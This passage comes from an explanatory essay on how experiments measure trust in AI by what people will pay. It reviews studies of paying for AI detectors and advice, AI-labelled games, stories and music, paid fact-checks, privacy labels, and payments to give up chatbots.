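| GPT-4o | Detector | 207 | 244 | 67.4% | 67.7% | −163 |
| GPT-4o | Peer | 110 | 92 | 68.8% | 70.0% | −51 |

Accuracy here is 100% minus the average error, and it includes articles that students revised without help. Students who read the GPT-4o articles scored below the 72.5% they would have got by answering "50" every time without reading.

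Students bid about twice as much for the detector as for a chat with a peer, and the gap was wider after they had seen feedback on the first 11 articles. But neither kind of help made a significant difference to accuracy. The last column compares expected earnings with and without help, assuming buyers pay the average price their bids would lead to. Buyers lost money on average in all four groups, though the loss from chatting with a peer about GPT-4o articles was not statistically significant when the researchers compared each person's own rounds with and without help. Fu and Hanaki also report losses roughly twice as large, which they calculate by charging buyers their full bids.

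When Fu and Hanaki ran the detector separately, 25 times on each article, it was more accurate than the students' first estimates on the easier GPT-2 text and less accurate on GPT-4o text. Even where the detector was more accurate than they were, students gained nothing measurable from it, so they may not have known when to follow it. The detector was a general chatbot from early 2025, so we can't infer much from it about how well current detectors work or what they would be worth.

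Before the task, students predicted how accurate they, their peers and GPT-4o would be. They overestimated GPT-4o on the hard articles and underestimated it on the easy ones, yet the average detector bid was almost the same for both. Students' bids were not consistently related to how much they overestimated GPT-4o. Students who overestimated themselves bid slightly less, as the formula predicts, though the link was weak.

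A much better predictor was what students thought other people would bid. For each extra yen by which a student overestimated the average first bid, her own was 0.6 to 0.7 yen higher. Fu and Hanaki suggest that people assume others are like themselves. Students who had no idea what the help was worth could also have based their bids on what they thought others would bid. In that case, much of the bid would be a guess about the price rather than a judgement of the AI.

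### Earlier studies of financial advice

Researchers had asked people to pay for algorithmic advice before chatbots became popular, but their payment methods make the amounts harder to interpret. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021), 449 online participants ran a virtual lemonade stand for two weeks of game time. Each day, they saw a weather forecast and decided how many cups to make. An adviser then recommended a number, which they could accept or ignore. The advice worked the same way for everyone, but some participants believed it came from a human expert and others believed it came from an algorithm, with or without a short explanation.

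The advice was perfect for several days, then recommended ten cups on a day when nobody wanted any. The share of participants who took the advice fell from 85.5% to 61% the next day. The drop was smaller when the algorithm's advice came with a statement of its accuracy or of the data behind the particular recommendation.

At the end of the game, participants said what they would pay to keep the advice. Those given an algorithm's advice without an explanation offered 1.0 coins on average (about 2 US cents), while those given any of the explanations offered 1.8. Even the vaguest explanation, that the algorithm used several years of data from lemonade stands, had an effect. In the stock experiment, by contrast, describing the algorithm did not raise bids.

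But participants in the lemonade game named their own price, and Ben David and colleagues do not describe a random draw, so participants may have offered less than the advice was worth to them. The comparison between explanations is still valid if everyone lowered their offers in the same way, but the amounts are hard to interpret.

The offers can still be compared with the value of the advice. A cup sold for 1 coin and cost about half a coin to make, and the weather forecast was right 80% of the time. Given the demand in each kind of weather, a player who made the best use of the forecast would earn about 1.6 coins a day on average, and a player with perfect advice would earn about 2.4. The advice was therefore worth at most about 0.8 coins a day to a skilled player. Less skilled players had more to gain, and it isn't clear how many days of advice participants thought they were buying, so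 an offer of 1.8 coins may or may not have been too high.

In *Delegation Decisions in Finance* (2023), Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues studied people who could hand over an investment decision entirely. Clients were most willing to delegate to an algorithm, less willing to delegate to finance professionals paid according to the client's result, and least willing to delegate to professionals paid a fixed amount. Clients who trusted the algorithm or the professionals delegated more often, and those who made better investment decisions on their own delegated less, which again fits the formula.

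According to Hanaki and colleagues, only clients who had chosen to delegate were asked for a bid, and their bids were similar for algorithms and professionals. Clients as a whole may still have valued the two differently, because these bids exclude everyone who refused to delegate. Suppose 60 out of 100 clients delegate to an algorithm and 40 out of 100 to a professional, and everyone who delegates would pay $10. The average bid is $10 in both cases. If the clients who refuse would pay nothing, the average over all clients is $6 for the algorithm and $4 for the professional. Hanaki and colleagues avoided this problem by taking a bid from every participant, including those who wanted to bid zero.

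### Too much trust, or a poor sense of what advice is worth?

Paying more for an AI's help than it is worth counts as overreliance under the looser definition. But too much trust in AI may not be the cause, because people in the same experiments also overpaid for advice from experts, fellow students and peers.

People may be bad at judging what advice is worth. Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) tested this in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* with 307 participants and computerised advisers. Participants guessed the colour of a ball from a jar of ten, most of them green, and earned 500 points if they were right. Each adviser had a known, equal chance of being perfect or defective, and a defective one was right half the time. Participants received one free piece of advice and could then pay for another from the same adviser about a new ball.

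With six green balls in the jar, a participant who always guesses green is right 60% of the time. If the free advice was "green", the adviser's next piece of advice has about a 77% chance of being right, so it is worth about 17% of 500 points, or 86 points. If the free advice was "blue", the next piece is worth 61 points, because a defective adviser names the rarer colour more often than a perfect one does. Both values are far above the fixed price of 5 points, but participants bought the advice only 55% of the time.

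With seven green balls, paid advice was worth 46 points if the adviser's free advice had been "green" and nothing if it had been "blue", but participants bought it about equally often in both cases. In later rounds, participants who wanted advice also bid for it under the random-price rule, and their bids did not depend on the free advice either. About half the participants did not change their opinion of the adviser after seeing the free advice.

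These people failed to distinguish good advice from bad. They did not overvalue advice in general, since many turned down advice worth more than ten times its price. Bregolin and colleagues relate this to a 2018 experiment by Sandro Ambuehl and Shengwu Li, who found that people pay too much for poor information and too little for good information. The algorithm's stock forecasts and the GPT-4o detector were both poor information, so we would expect even people with no special faith in AI to overpay for them. The same people might well pay too little for advice from a very accurate AI.

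Bregolin and colleagues also found that participants bought advice about 8 percentage points less often when they had to state how likely the adviser was to be perfect. These participants took part later than the others, so timing could also have affected the result. But the result supports the idea that comparison questions lowered bids in the second stock experiment.

Bids tend to drift towards the middle of the range, which would add to the overpayment because the middle in the stock experiments was 5 points, well above what any of the advice was worth. In the tests with items of known value, bids shrank to about five eighths of their true distance from the middle. If bids for stock advice shrank by the same proportion, students in the first experiment valued their peers' forecasts at about 1.8 points, not far above the 1.2 points they gained. The same correction leaves the experts' forecasts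 at 3.7 points and the algorithm's at 5, so the drift can't explain the overpayment for those. But an average bid of 5 is also what we would see if students had no idea what the algorithm was worth and picked numbers around the middle.

Students bid about twice as much for the detector as for a chat with a peer, which is the best evidence of a special premium for AI. But talking to a stranger takes effort and can be embarrassing, and the peer was another student with no more experience of the task, so AI may not explain the whole gap. The premium mostly disappears when the alternative is a human expert. Students bid slightly more for the algorithm in the first stock experiment and slightly less at the start of the second. They seem to have paid for apparent expertise, whether it came from a person or a machine.

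In the first stock experiment, students bid nearly the same for the algorithm's advice as for the experts', so the algorithm's larger losses don't show that students trusted it more. Its advice happened to be worse, which nobody could have known before the first bid. The students' failure to cut their bids enough after 20 rounds of feedback is stronger evidence of a mistake, but they made that mistake with the experts too.

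Researchers could separate the two explanations by selling identical forecasts under an AI label and a human label, at several levels of accuracy, and telling only some buyers how accurate the forecasts are. If people just misjudge the value of advice, they should overpay for poor forecasts and underpay for good ones under both labels. If they trust AI too much, they should bid more under the AI label, and the difference should be smaller among buyers who are told the accuracy.

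## Bidding for AI-made products

When someone bids for a computer game after trying it, her bid mainly reflects the game's quality and her own taste. She already knows most of what matters to her, and if she had fun, she will pay to play more, whatever she thought of its maker beforehand. A student who buys a share-price forecast, by contrast, can't tell how good it is until the price moves.

Trust can still affect the bid through the parts of the game the bidder hasn't seen. After playing one level, she has to guess whether the next is as good, and learning that an AI made the game may change her guess. But the same information could also lower her bid for reasons unrelated to trust. She might want human designers to earn a living, or like the idea that a person made the game.

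Fortune (2026) reports two possible reasons why AI-made apps are less popular than others. Inexperienced people may be using AI to make worse apps, or customers may value human work for its own sake. Sales figures alone don't separate these effects. To find out whether customers care about an app's origin, a researcher has to vary what they know about that origin without changing the app.

### Separating the label from the product

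The simplest design gives everyone the same product but tells half of them that a person made it and half that an AI did. Any systematic difference in bids must then come from the label, but half the participants are given a false one.

Researchers can avoid lying by using both AI-made and human-made products and showing true labels to only some bidders. Suppose people bid 50 cents for AI-made songs and 45 for human-made ones without labels, and 44 and 48 with labels. The AI songs go from 5 cents ahead to 4 cents behind, so the labels lowered bids for them by 9 cents relative to the human songs. The 5-cent lead without labels reflects how much people liked the songs themselves.

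People who see no label may still guess, though. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of AI-generated art, found that they tend to credit the works they like to humans. Suppose bidders would pay h more for a product if they knew a person had made it. Without labels, they think there is a probability g₁ that a human-made product is human-made, and a probability g₂ that an AI-made one is. Adding labels then reduces the AI products' lead by

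h × [1 − (g₁ − g₂)].

If bidders can't tell human and AI work apart without labels, g₁ equals g₂ and the experiment measures the whole of h. If they can tell perfectly, the labels give them no new information, and the measured effect is zero however much they prefer human work. A study that finds no effect of labels therefore has to show that bidders couldn't guess which products were AI-made before it can conclude that they have no preference.

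*Valuing AI Art* (2026) describes a plan for auctions of art prints and of mugs with haiku on them, in which every bidder sees a true label and the researchers match the human and AI items beforehand. In a first test, people estimate the chance that a person made each item. For the prints, the researchers keep only images for which the average answer is not significantly different from 50%. A second group then says what it would pay for the unlabelled images, so that the researchers can choose ten human and ten AI images with similar values. In the auctions, groups of four bid real money, up to £12 each. One weakness is that a picture will pass the first test even if half the testers are sure that a person made it and half are sure that an AI did, because the average answer will still be about 50%.

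### The computer-game market

Conlon and Schwardmann compared bids with and without true labels in an experiment with 1,025 Americans and more than 1,600 computer games. In July 2026, 296 participants designed three games each. They began with a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks, and improved it by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. For the games that AI designed on its own, a language model received one request to make the plain game "much more creative, engaging, and fun to play", and the coding agent built what it suggested. Unlike the human designers, the AI could not test the game and revise it.

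The same participants then became customers. Each tried the plain game and another participant's redesigned game, then bid to play the redesigned game instead of the plain one. The bidding followed the random-price rule, with prices from $0 to $1. Customers bid $0.47 on average for AI-designed games and $0.37 for human-designed ones.

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 180 game developers, graphic designers and content creators to design more games, and 549 new customers to bid on a mixture of professional, amateur and AI games. Customers still bid less for the professionals' games than for the AI's, by 0.16 standard deviations, or about 5 cents if bids varied as much as in the first study.

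Some customers learned whether a game came from a person working with an AI or from an AI alone, while others learned nothing about its origin. The table shows how much more customers bid for the AI's games than for human-designed ones.

| Customers | AI premium without labels | AI premium with labels | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 11.8 cents | 7.5 cents | 0.33 |
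| Both groups of customers combined | 6.8 cents | 6.0 cents | 0.79 |

Customers who saw the labels correctly recalled a game's origin 92.8% of the time when asked just after bidding. Since a guess would be right half the time, they probably remembered in about 86% of cases and guessed in the rest. Customers without labels could not tell the AI's games from people's. They put the chance of human design at 59.3% for the AI's games and 58.2% for people's games, even though the matching-probability method rewarded them for accurate answers. By the formula above, the comparison should therefore capture nearly all of any preference for human-designed games.

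The result rules out a large preference but not a modest one. A p-value of 0.79 for a difference of 0.8 cents implies a standard error of about 3 cents, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5 cents in favour of AI to 7 cents in favour of humans. A 7-cent preference would be nearly a fifth of the average bid for a human-designed game in the first study. Misbidding also tends to shrink differences between bids, so the true preference could be a little larger. There is stronger evidence that customers paid more for AI games even when they knew the games' origin (p < 0.001).

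The labels also differed less than "human or AI" suggests, because the coding agent had written every game. Customers who worried about bugs in AI-written code, or who disliked AI on principle, had as much reason to lower their bids on the human-designed games as on the others. The experiment tests whether people will pay for a human to direct the AI, not whether they will pay to avoid AI.

Quality had a much clearer effect on bids. The 549 new customers rated each game from 1 to 9 for fun, creativity, polish and clarity. When a customer's combined rating of a game was one standard deviation higher, her bid was about 15 cents higher. This estimate compares each customer's bids with her own other bids, so it can't arise just because generous people give high ratings and high bids. Of the four ratings, fun was the most strongly linked to bids, at 14.9 cents. Customers rated the AI's games 0.21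 standard deviations above the professionals', which would explain about 3 cents of the 5-cent difference in bids.

The designers' predictions suggest what might have happened if customers had bid before playing. Before seeing the AI's idea for a game, amateurs predicted that a customer would pay 9 cents less for the AI's game than for their own, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. After reading the idea, which was only a paragraph long, both groups expected the AI's game to do better. Pride in their own work probably influenced the first predictions, along with a low opinion of what AI would produce.

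### One story, two authors

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 Americans begin the same short story in December 2024. Participants first read about Jason Brown, an acclaimed author whose work the story represented. GPT-4 had written the story, which was about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. Abel and Johnson told half the participants this and left the other half to assume that Brown was the author.

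Abel and Johnson interrupted the story just as the professor began replying to a student who had used AI for an assignment. To read the end, participants could give up part of a 50-cent bonus or spend up to six minutes transcribing text. They stated the most they would give of each, and the computer chose money or time at random and applied the random-price rule to that bid. Asking for work as well as money is useful because 20 cents matters less to some people than to others.

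| | Story attributed to Brown | Difference under the AI label (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Most they would pay | 18.0 cents | −0.2 (1.3) |
| Most they would work | 2.34 minutes | −0.04 (0.13) |
| Time spent on the first part | 162 seconds | −4 (7) |
| "The narrator sounds authentic" (0–10) | 6.9 | −0.8 (0.2) |
| "Deserves to be published in a top literary journal" (0–10) | 4.6 | −0.8 (0.2) |
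| "The idea of the story was creative and original" (0–10) | 6.2 | −0.5 (0.2) |

On an index of seven such ratings, the story scored 0.28 standard deviations lower under the AI label (p < 0.001). But participants were willing to pay and work about as much to finish it under either label. Abel and Johnson suggest that people's stated bias against AI writing may not affect their behavior.

The bids conflict with the ratings less than this suggests. Participants who rated the story one standard deviation higher bid 4.8 cents more for the ending. If the label affected bids only through the ratings, a ratings drop of 0.28 standard deviations should lower bids by about 1.3 cents. The confidence interval for the actual difference runs from a drop of about 3 cents to a rise of about 2, so the result is consistent with both the predicted effect and no effect. The slider for entering bids also started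 at the mean value, which may have pulled both groups' bids towards the same number.

Some of the ratings also have little to do with wanting to read on. A reader who knows that a machine wrote the story has reason to rate it as less authentic, but she may be just as curious about what the professor decides. She also bids after reading half the story, and someone who would never start an AI-written story might still pay to finish one. Abel and Johnson acknowledge this limit, though they note that reading times, which cover the story from its first line, hardly differed either.

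After the bidding, Abel and Johnson asked participants whether they would have bid differently if the author had been human instead of AI, or vice versa. About 62% said no, 36.6% said they would pay more for human writing, and 1.5% said they would pay more for AI writing. Among those who said they valued human writing more, ratings were half a standard deviation lower under the AI label, but bids were again almost the same under both labels.

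Two problems weaken this comparison as evidence that people fail to act on their principles. Only about 240 people said they valued human writing more, so the difference between their bids under the two labels has a standard error of about 2 cents. The lower ratings would predict a drop of 2.4 cents, which a group this small could easily fail to show. People also answered the question after learning who had supposedly written the story. Someone who disliked the story and believed an AI wrote it might say she would have paid more for a human's, but she would not have said so if she had thought Brown wrote it. The group may therefore contain different sorts of people under each label.

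Participants who said they would pay more for human writing mostly gave reasons that had little to do with trust: 81% said that human writing was more meaningful, 64% cared about writers' livelihoods, and 33% had ethical or environmental concerns about AI. Even if they had bid less under the AI label, it would have been wrong to conclude that they doubted the AI's ability to write a good ending.

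The label did change what people expected of the unread half. Participants who knew that an AI had written the story were about 8 percentage points more likely to predict that the professor would use AI himself, and they expected him to be happier with the result. They seem to have suspected the author of favouring AI. That suspicion does little harm to a reader of fiction and may even add interest, but it would be a good reason not to rely on a product review or a news report.

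### Where labels do lower bids

The main evidence that AI labels affect what people will pay comes from music. In *When Music is Made by AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) played human-made and AI-made songs to 1,248 German-speaking fans of pop and electronic dance music, and told only some of them which songs were AI-made. Listeners generally couldn't tell the difference. Those who weren't told slightly preferred the AI songs and valued them as highly as the human ones. Learning that a song was AI-made lowered both people's wish to hear it again and the amount they would pay. Friedrichsen and colleagues attribute this effect mainly to pop listeners. In an earlier experiment, they used only electronic dance music and found that labels did not lower people's evaluations.

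These listeners had already heard the song, so they learned nothing new about its sound from the label. Doubt about the song's quality therefore doesn't easily explain the drop in what they would pay. Pop fans may care more about who is singing, or may want their money to go to musicians. Electronic dance music already sounds machine-made, so its fans may mind AI less. The designers in the game market were anonymous, which could explain why customers there showed no clear preference for them. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that some familiarity between makers and buyers might create such a preference.

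*Liking Without Endorsing* reports that people start with lower expectations of AI music, but that information about authorship has less influence on their judgments of quality after they listen. According to the University of Dayton, the same researchers did not find this pattern with poetry. The music finding is compatible with the drop in willingness to pay, because someone can think a song is good and still not want to pay for it.

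Labels have larger effects when nobody has to pay. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), a survey about creative work, 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made work than for AI-made work, twice the share in Abel and Johnson's experiment. Columbia Business School describes a 2023 study in which people valued art 62% less when it carried an AI label. People tend to overstate what they would pay when no purchase follows, and may also overstate what they would pay for a principle. The products also differ, and the origin of a painting that someone owns and displays may matter more than the origin of a game someone plays for a minute.

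### Paying for well-written text

*Artificial Aesthetics*, a 2026 paper by Arbaaz Karim, examines whether people will pay more for AI text they find better written. The 117 participants read four AI models' answers to three requests: explain opportunity cost to a beginner, draft an email to a manager, and help choose between two holidays. The models were identified only by letters. Participants rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Karim averaged prose quality and originality into a style score, and clarity, tone and conciseness into a function score. Participants then chose a model and made a single bid of up to $15 for premium access to it.

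The average bid was $6.70, and 12.8% of participants bid nothing. Holding function constant, people who gave their chosen model one more point for style bid 52 cents more, with a standard error of 65 cents. Karim concludes that users expect good style from any model and won't pay extra for it.

The data don't support so firm a conclusion. The 95% confidence interval runs from −$0.76 to $1.79 per point, so the study is compatible with a style premium of more than a quarter of the average bid. The interval is wide partly because people who liked a model's style usually liked its function too (the correlation was 0.74). This makes it hard to tell which they were paying for, and widens the interval by about half compared with what it would be if the scores were unrelated.

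Function didn't predict bids either. People who gave their model one more point for function bid 33 cents less, with a standard error of 67 cents, and the two scores together explained less than 1% of the variation in bids. The bids probably contained little information about the models, since it is hard to believe that people won't pay for clear and useful text.

There are several reasons why bids might not follow ratings. Nobody carried out the bids, and Karim warns that this could have weakened any link between the two. The average bid was also close to $7.50, the middle of the range, and bids tend to drift towards the middle. Each person bid only once, on a model they had chosen themselves, so the analysis had to compare one person's bid with another's. Differences in income or in how much people already used AI could easily hide the effect of style. The game market avoided this by having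 each customer bid on several games, good and bad.

Karim found a large style premium of $3.77 per point among people who chose ChatGPT (p = 0.024), and interprets it as a sign of the brand's appeal. But only about 20 people chose ChatGPT, and none of them knew which model it was. Correcting for separate tests on four models would also raise the p-value to about 0.1.

Even a well-measured premium for style would reveal little about trust, because participants could see for themselves whether an email was elegant. They would have needed trust to rely on an explanation of economics they couldn't check, but in the experiment they lost nothing if the explanation was wrong.

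### Products with hidden faults

Faults often matter less in things that people buy to enjoy. In *The Creativity of AI* (Prisse, 2026), people graded and bid for human-made drawings and AI versions of them. AI landscapes drew higher bids than the human originals, and errors in the AI drawings did not make them seem less creative. By contrast, a buyer may not notice an error in a tax return until it costs her money.

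Researchers could measure how much inspection reduces the role of trust by varying when people bid. In a game market, half the customers could bid after reading only the label and a short description, and half after playing. If the AI label lowered bids by 10 cents before play and by 1 cent afterwards, about 9 cents of the initial drop would reflect low expectations that playing corrected. The remaining cent could reflect a preference for human work, or doubts about parts of the game that customers hadn't reached.

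Bids would depend more on trust if buyers couldn't judge the product by looking at it. Anthis and colleagues did something similar by selling attempts at diagrams before anyone knew whether they would succeed. A researcher could get the same effect with a finished product, such as a one-page summary of a long report. The buyer would use the summary to answer a question and earn $1 if she was right. She could see whether the summary was well written, but she wouldn't have time to check its accuracy against the report.

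Labels alone would not separate trust from taste, because some people might dislike using an AI summary even if they were sure it was correct. A guarantee could help, with half the buyers receiving the $1 even if a mistake in the summary led them to the wrong answer. Suppose that without the guarantee, people bid 85 cents for a summary with a human label and 65 cents for the same summary with an AI label. With the guarantee, they bid 95 and 90. The remaining 5-cent gap would reflect a dislike of AI summaries, since an error could no longer cost the buyer anything. The other 15 cents of the original 20-cent gap would reflect doubts about the AI's accuracy. This works only if buyers believe the guarantee and it covers everything they could lose. If a wrong answer would also embarrass them, some of their distrust would still lower their bids for AI summaries under the guarantee and be mistaken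 for taste.

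## Paying to check AI output, and being paid to accept or give it up

If a guarantee against mistakes raises people's bids for an AI summary from 65 cents to 90, they should be willing to pay 25 cents for the guarantee alone. People who doubt the AI more should pay more for the guarantee, so a higher payment signals less trust.

### What a check is worth

Suppose an AI's answer is wrong with probability q, relying on a wrong answer costs L, and a check always prevents that loss. Paying for the check replaces an average loss of qL with a fee, so a risk-neutral person will pay up to qL. An accountant who expects a mistake in one AI summary out of five, each costing her $50, should pay up to $10 to have somebody else check a summary. If she will pay at most $5, she seems to expect a mistake in one summary out of ten.

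This assumes she trusts the checker. A check that catches only a share d of mistakes is worth about dqL, so a low payment can mean either that she trusts the AI or that she doubts the check. Doubts about the AI detector in Fu and Hanaki's experiment were justified, because students with access to help, from the detector or a peer, removed less of their initial error than students who reread the article alone.

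Caution raises the payment for a check, because the check replaces a gamble with a certain cost. Using the same utility function u as before, the highest acceptable fee c satisfies

u(w − c) = (1 − q)·u(w) + q·u(w − L),

where w is what the person has if nothing goes wrong. Caution lowers a bid on the AI's success, so it might seem that a researcher could detect caution by using both designs. But doubting the AI also lowers the bid and raises the payment.

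The table shows what four people would pay when 50 cents is at stake. The cautious person has logarithmic utility and either 50 cents to bet or $1 to protect. The last column shows what each person would pay for a bet that pays 50 cents if the AI fails.

| | Bid on success | Payment for a check | Bid on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects 60% success, risk-neutral | 30.0 cents | 20.0 cents | 20.0 cents |
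| Expects 60% success, cautious | 23.6 cents | 24.2 cents | 14.9 cents |
| Expects 60% success, counts losses double | 21.4 cents | 20.0 cents | 12.5 cents |
| Expects 47% success, risk-neutral | 23.5 cents | 26.5 cents | 26.5 cents |

The cautious person and the doubter bid almost the same on success, and the amounts they would pay for a check differ by only about 2 cents. If people misbid by as much as they did in tests of the random-price rule, nobody could tell the two apart. The two designs are better at identifying someone who counts losses double. She bids little on success but doesn't pay extra for a check, because the fee and the mistake are both losses to her. Adding the bet on failure separates all four people, since doubt raises that bid and caution lowers it.

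Using both designs also helps to detect misbidding. If a person is risk-neutral, her bid on success and the amount she offers for a check should add up to 50 cents, whatever she believes about the AI. If they add up to 25 cents, she is probably bidding low on both, as if she were starting a negotiation.

### Buying a fact-check

*Do People Trust ChatGPT to Write Accurate Statements?* (Buchanan and Hickman, 2023) reports a summer 2023 experiment that tested whether people would pay to check a paragraph for factual errors. Participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether the paragraph was accurate. They could trust it, not trust it, or buy a fact-check, which guaranteed them a smaller bonus.

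The plan was to recruit 450 people. Of these, 150 would read a paragraph knowing that ChatGPT had written it, and 150 would read one knowing that a human had. The other 150 would not learn who the author was, and about half of them would read each kind of text. These readers guessed the author.

Readers who knew whether a human or ChatGPT had written a paragraph were equally sceptical of both, and they bought more fact-checks than uninformed readers did. According to Buchanan's summary, *Trusting ChatGPT at JBEE* (2024), informed readers were also less likely to trust their own judgement of the paragraph's accuracy. Buchanan and Hickman had expected readers to trust human authors more, because ChatGPT was known for serious errors such as invented citations. Among uninformed readers, those who believed that a human had written the paragraph trusted it more.

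People tend to credit work they like to humans, so uninformed readers who found the paragraph convincing may have both trusted it and guessed "human" for that reason. Their result therefore doesn't show that believing in a human author made them more trusting. The study also found no difference between the two labels, but with 150 people in each group, it could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points.

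Buying a fact-check also does not clearly show distrust of the author. Suppose a reader thinks the paragraph contains an error with probability q, a correct judgement earns a bonus B whether or not there is an error, and the fact-check costs c. Trusting the paragraph earns (1 − q)B on average, not trusting it earns qB, and checking earns B − c, so checking is best only when c is less than both qB and (1 − q)B. With a $1 bonus and a 20-cent fee, the reader should buy the check if she thinks the chance of an error is between 20% and 80%. If she is 90% sure that ChatGPT got something wrong, she should choose "not trust" without buying the check.

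Fact-check purchases measure uncertainty, which rises with distrust only up to a point. This fits the finding that people who knew who had written the text had less confidence in their own judgement. Knowing this may have made them think harder about possible errors, whoever the author was. A purchase at a fixed fee shows only that a reader's uncertainty was above a threshold, whereas a bid for the check would have shown how uncertain each reader was.

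Buchanan calls the paper a product of 2023, and readers' expectations of AI text have probably changed since. Later research supports parts of the paper. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, with or without being told its origin. The label did not make the message less persuasive. This is consistent with the fact-check experiment, where people treated human and AI authors similarly, but it doesn't show whether labels make people check more.

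People also may not follow the qL formula closely. Under the formula, a higher reward for accuracy should lead to more checking, because it raises the cost of a mistake. But *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, by Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang, found that paying people for accuracy did not make them check news stories more. People did check less when they thought it was easy to tell whether a story was true, which fits the formula better, because they would have expected fewer mistakes.

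In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified a language model's output, and 51% said they did so selectively, depending partly on the stakes. Self-reports may exaggerate how careful people are, but a small bonus in an experiment is also a poor stand-in for the consequences of a mistake at work. Those who didn't verify mostly seemed to lack the expertise to do so. Selling a ready-made check removes this obstacle, so it can reveal doubts that don't show in people's ordinary behaviour.

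### A label for secure AI

Erlei and colleagues sold a label that offered privacy protection to users of an AI shopping assistant. The 610 participants knew exactly what the assistant would earn them, so they had no reason to doubt its output, but they had to decide whether to trust it with their data.

Participants could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins, or share personal details with the assistant and get a basket worth 35. In the privacy groups, the details might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would charge the participant 30 coins more for a later purchase. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. In the neutral groups, shared details could not leak, but a lottery imposed the same surcharge with the same odds.

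Participants then bid for a label that would remove the risk in a second round with a new assistant. Those in the neutral groups bid to avoid the lottery instead. At a 30% risk, the expected loss (qL) is 9 coins, but participants who had used the assistant and knew the odds bid 17.3 on average. Even someone very worried about privacy has no reason to bid above 15, because they could take the standard basket and give up only 15 coins.

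People who avoided the assistant bid 13.6 coins for the label, while people who used it bid 17.7. Erlei and colleagues had predicted the opposite, since the avoiders seemed more worried. Perhaps some avoiders disliked sharing their data at all, in which case a label against leaks would be of little use to them.

The bids are weak evidence of strong demand for privacy protection, though Erlei and colleagues interpret them that way. The average bid was close to 15 coins, which they had calculated as the best bid for an avoider, but 15 was also the middle of the range, and bids tend to move toward the middle anyway. Bids were also similar in the neutral groups, where no data could leak. Most of what people paid therefore probably reflected a wish to avoid the surcharge, or confusion about how to bid, rather than distrust of how the AI handled data.

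Participants could revise their bids after learning whether they had been unlucky in the first round, and these revisions are better evidence. After a leak, people who had shared their preferences raised their bids by 3.65 coins, and people who had shared demographic details raised theirs by 2.86. People who lost the neutral lottery lowered theirs by 0.23. A leak from the first assistant gave little information about the second, and none to participants who already knew that the risk was 30%, so the increases seem to reflect how people felt about the leak. Participants in the privacy groups did report stronger feelings of betrayal.

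### Being paid to use AI

The first stage of the same experiment paid people an extra 15 coins (30 US cents) to use the AI assistant, so those who refused wanted more than that to accept the risk of a surcharge and share their data. When participants knew the risk was 30%, about half refused, even though using the assistant would have left them 6 coins better off on average. About the same share refused in the neutral groups, so caution about the surcharge explains the refusals better than distrust does.

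The results were different when the odds were vague. In the neutral group, 56% of participants chose the assistant, compared with 42% of those who shared their preferences and 34% of those who shared demographic details. Since everyone faced the same possible surcharge, the gaps of 14 and 22 percentage points suggest that people were reluctant to risk the leak itself. But a single price can't show how much more those who refused would have needed to accept it.

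Researchers can also offer people different pay for letting AI do part of their work. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), 379 American online workers chose between writing a text alone for $3 and writing it with ChatGPT's help for a different amount. On average, they would give up 85 cents to have ChatGPT draft the text, but only 10 cents to have it edit their own draft. They gave up pay mainly to save effort, and trust had little to do with their choice if a poor draft would not reduce their pay.

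To make trust matter more, a researcher could have participants answer a question that pays $1 if correct, then state the least they would accept to have an AI's answer replace their own. If a participant thinks she has a 70% chance of being right and the AI has a 60% chance, she should ask for 10 cents. She might ask for 30 cents because she is proud of her answer or dislikes giving up control. The researcher could also ask her price for replacing her answer with another person's, at the same known accuracy. Comparing the two prices would show how much of the extra 20 cents is specific to AI.

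### Being paid to give up AI

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a payment. Each person saw one of seven amounts between $1 and $500. By comparing how many people accepted each amount, the researchers estimated a mean willingness to accept of $124.50 in March 2026, up from $98 in July 2025. The median rose from about $3 to about $11.

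The mean is so far above the median because a minority of users wanted very large payments. The mean also depends on the researchers' decision to cap values at $500, an amount that 12% of people refused. If the same people would also have refused $1,000, raising the cap to $1,000 would add about $60 to the mean.

Nobody gave up AI or received the money. Hypothetical questions tend to inflate what people say they would pay, but they may lower what people say they would accept. *Cheap Talk with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Lee, 2023) found that the median price for giving up Facebook for a week was $4.94 when the question was hypothetical and $15.61 when some participants would really have to do it. In both kinds of question, people may say yes too easily when they won't have to follow through.

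Studies with real consequences have a different problem, because researchers have to check that people do what they agreed to do. Lee told participants that this would involve deactivating their accounts and monitoring them. When he used a survey method designed to make hypothetical answers more truthful, the median price was $11.58, but it rose to $15.00 when participants imagined the same monitoring. About $3 of the real price therefore seems to have been compensation for being watched. Monitoring AI use would be harder still, because people can use AI through many services and often encounter it in search results without choosing to.

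The survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues also did not separate trust from usefulness. How often people used AI was the strongest predictor of the payment they would accept to give it up, and the median was about $37 higher for regular users than for infrequent ones. Regular users may trust AI more, but they also lose more by giving it up. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026, but this does not show that trust fell.

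The accountant should want a high price to give up a tool that she says she doesn't trust. An unchecked summary costs her $10 on average, against $60 for reading the contract, so she should want $50 per contract to give up the tool. If it became perfectly reliable, she would want $60, only a fifth more. Habit could raise her price further if she dreads going back to reading contracts or has forgotten how to do it quickly.

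She would probably also ask more for the tool than she would have paid for it before she had it. The usual explanation is loss aversion. Suppose losses count λ times as much as gains, and an item is worth v. A buyer feels the price as a loss, so she pays at most v/λ. An owner feels giving up the item as a loss, so she asks for at least λv. If λ is 2 and v is $10, the buyer pays at most $5 and the owner asks for at least $20, even though they like the item equally.

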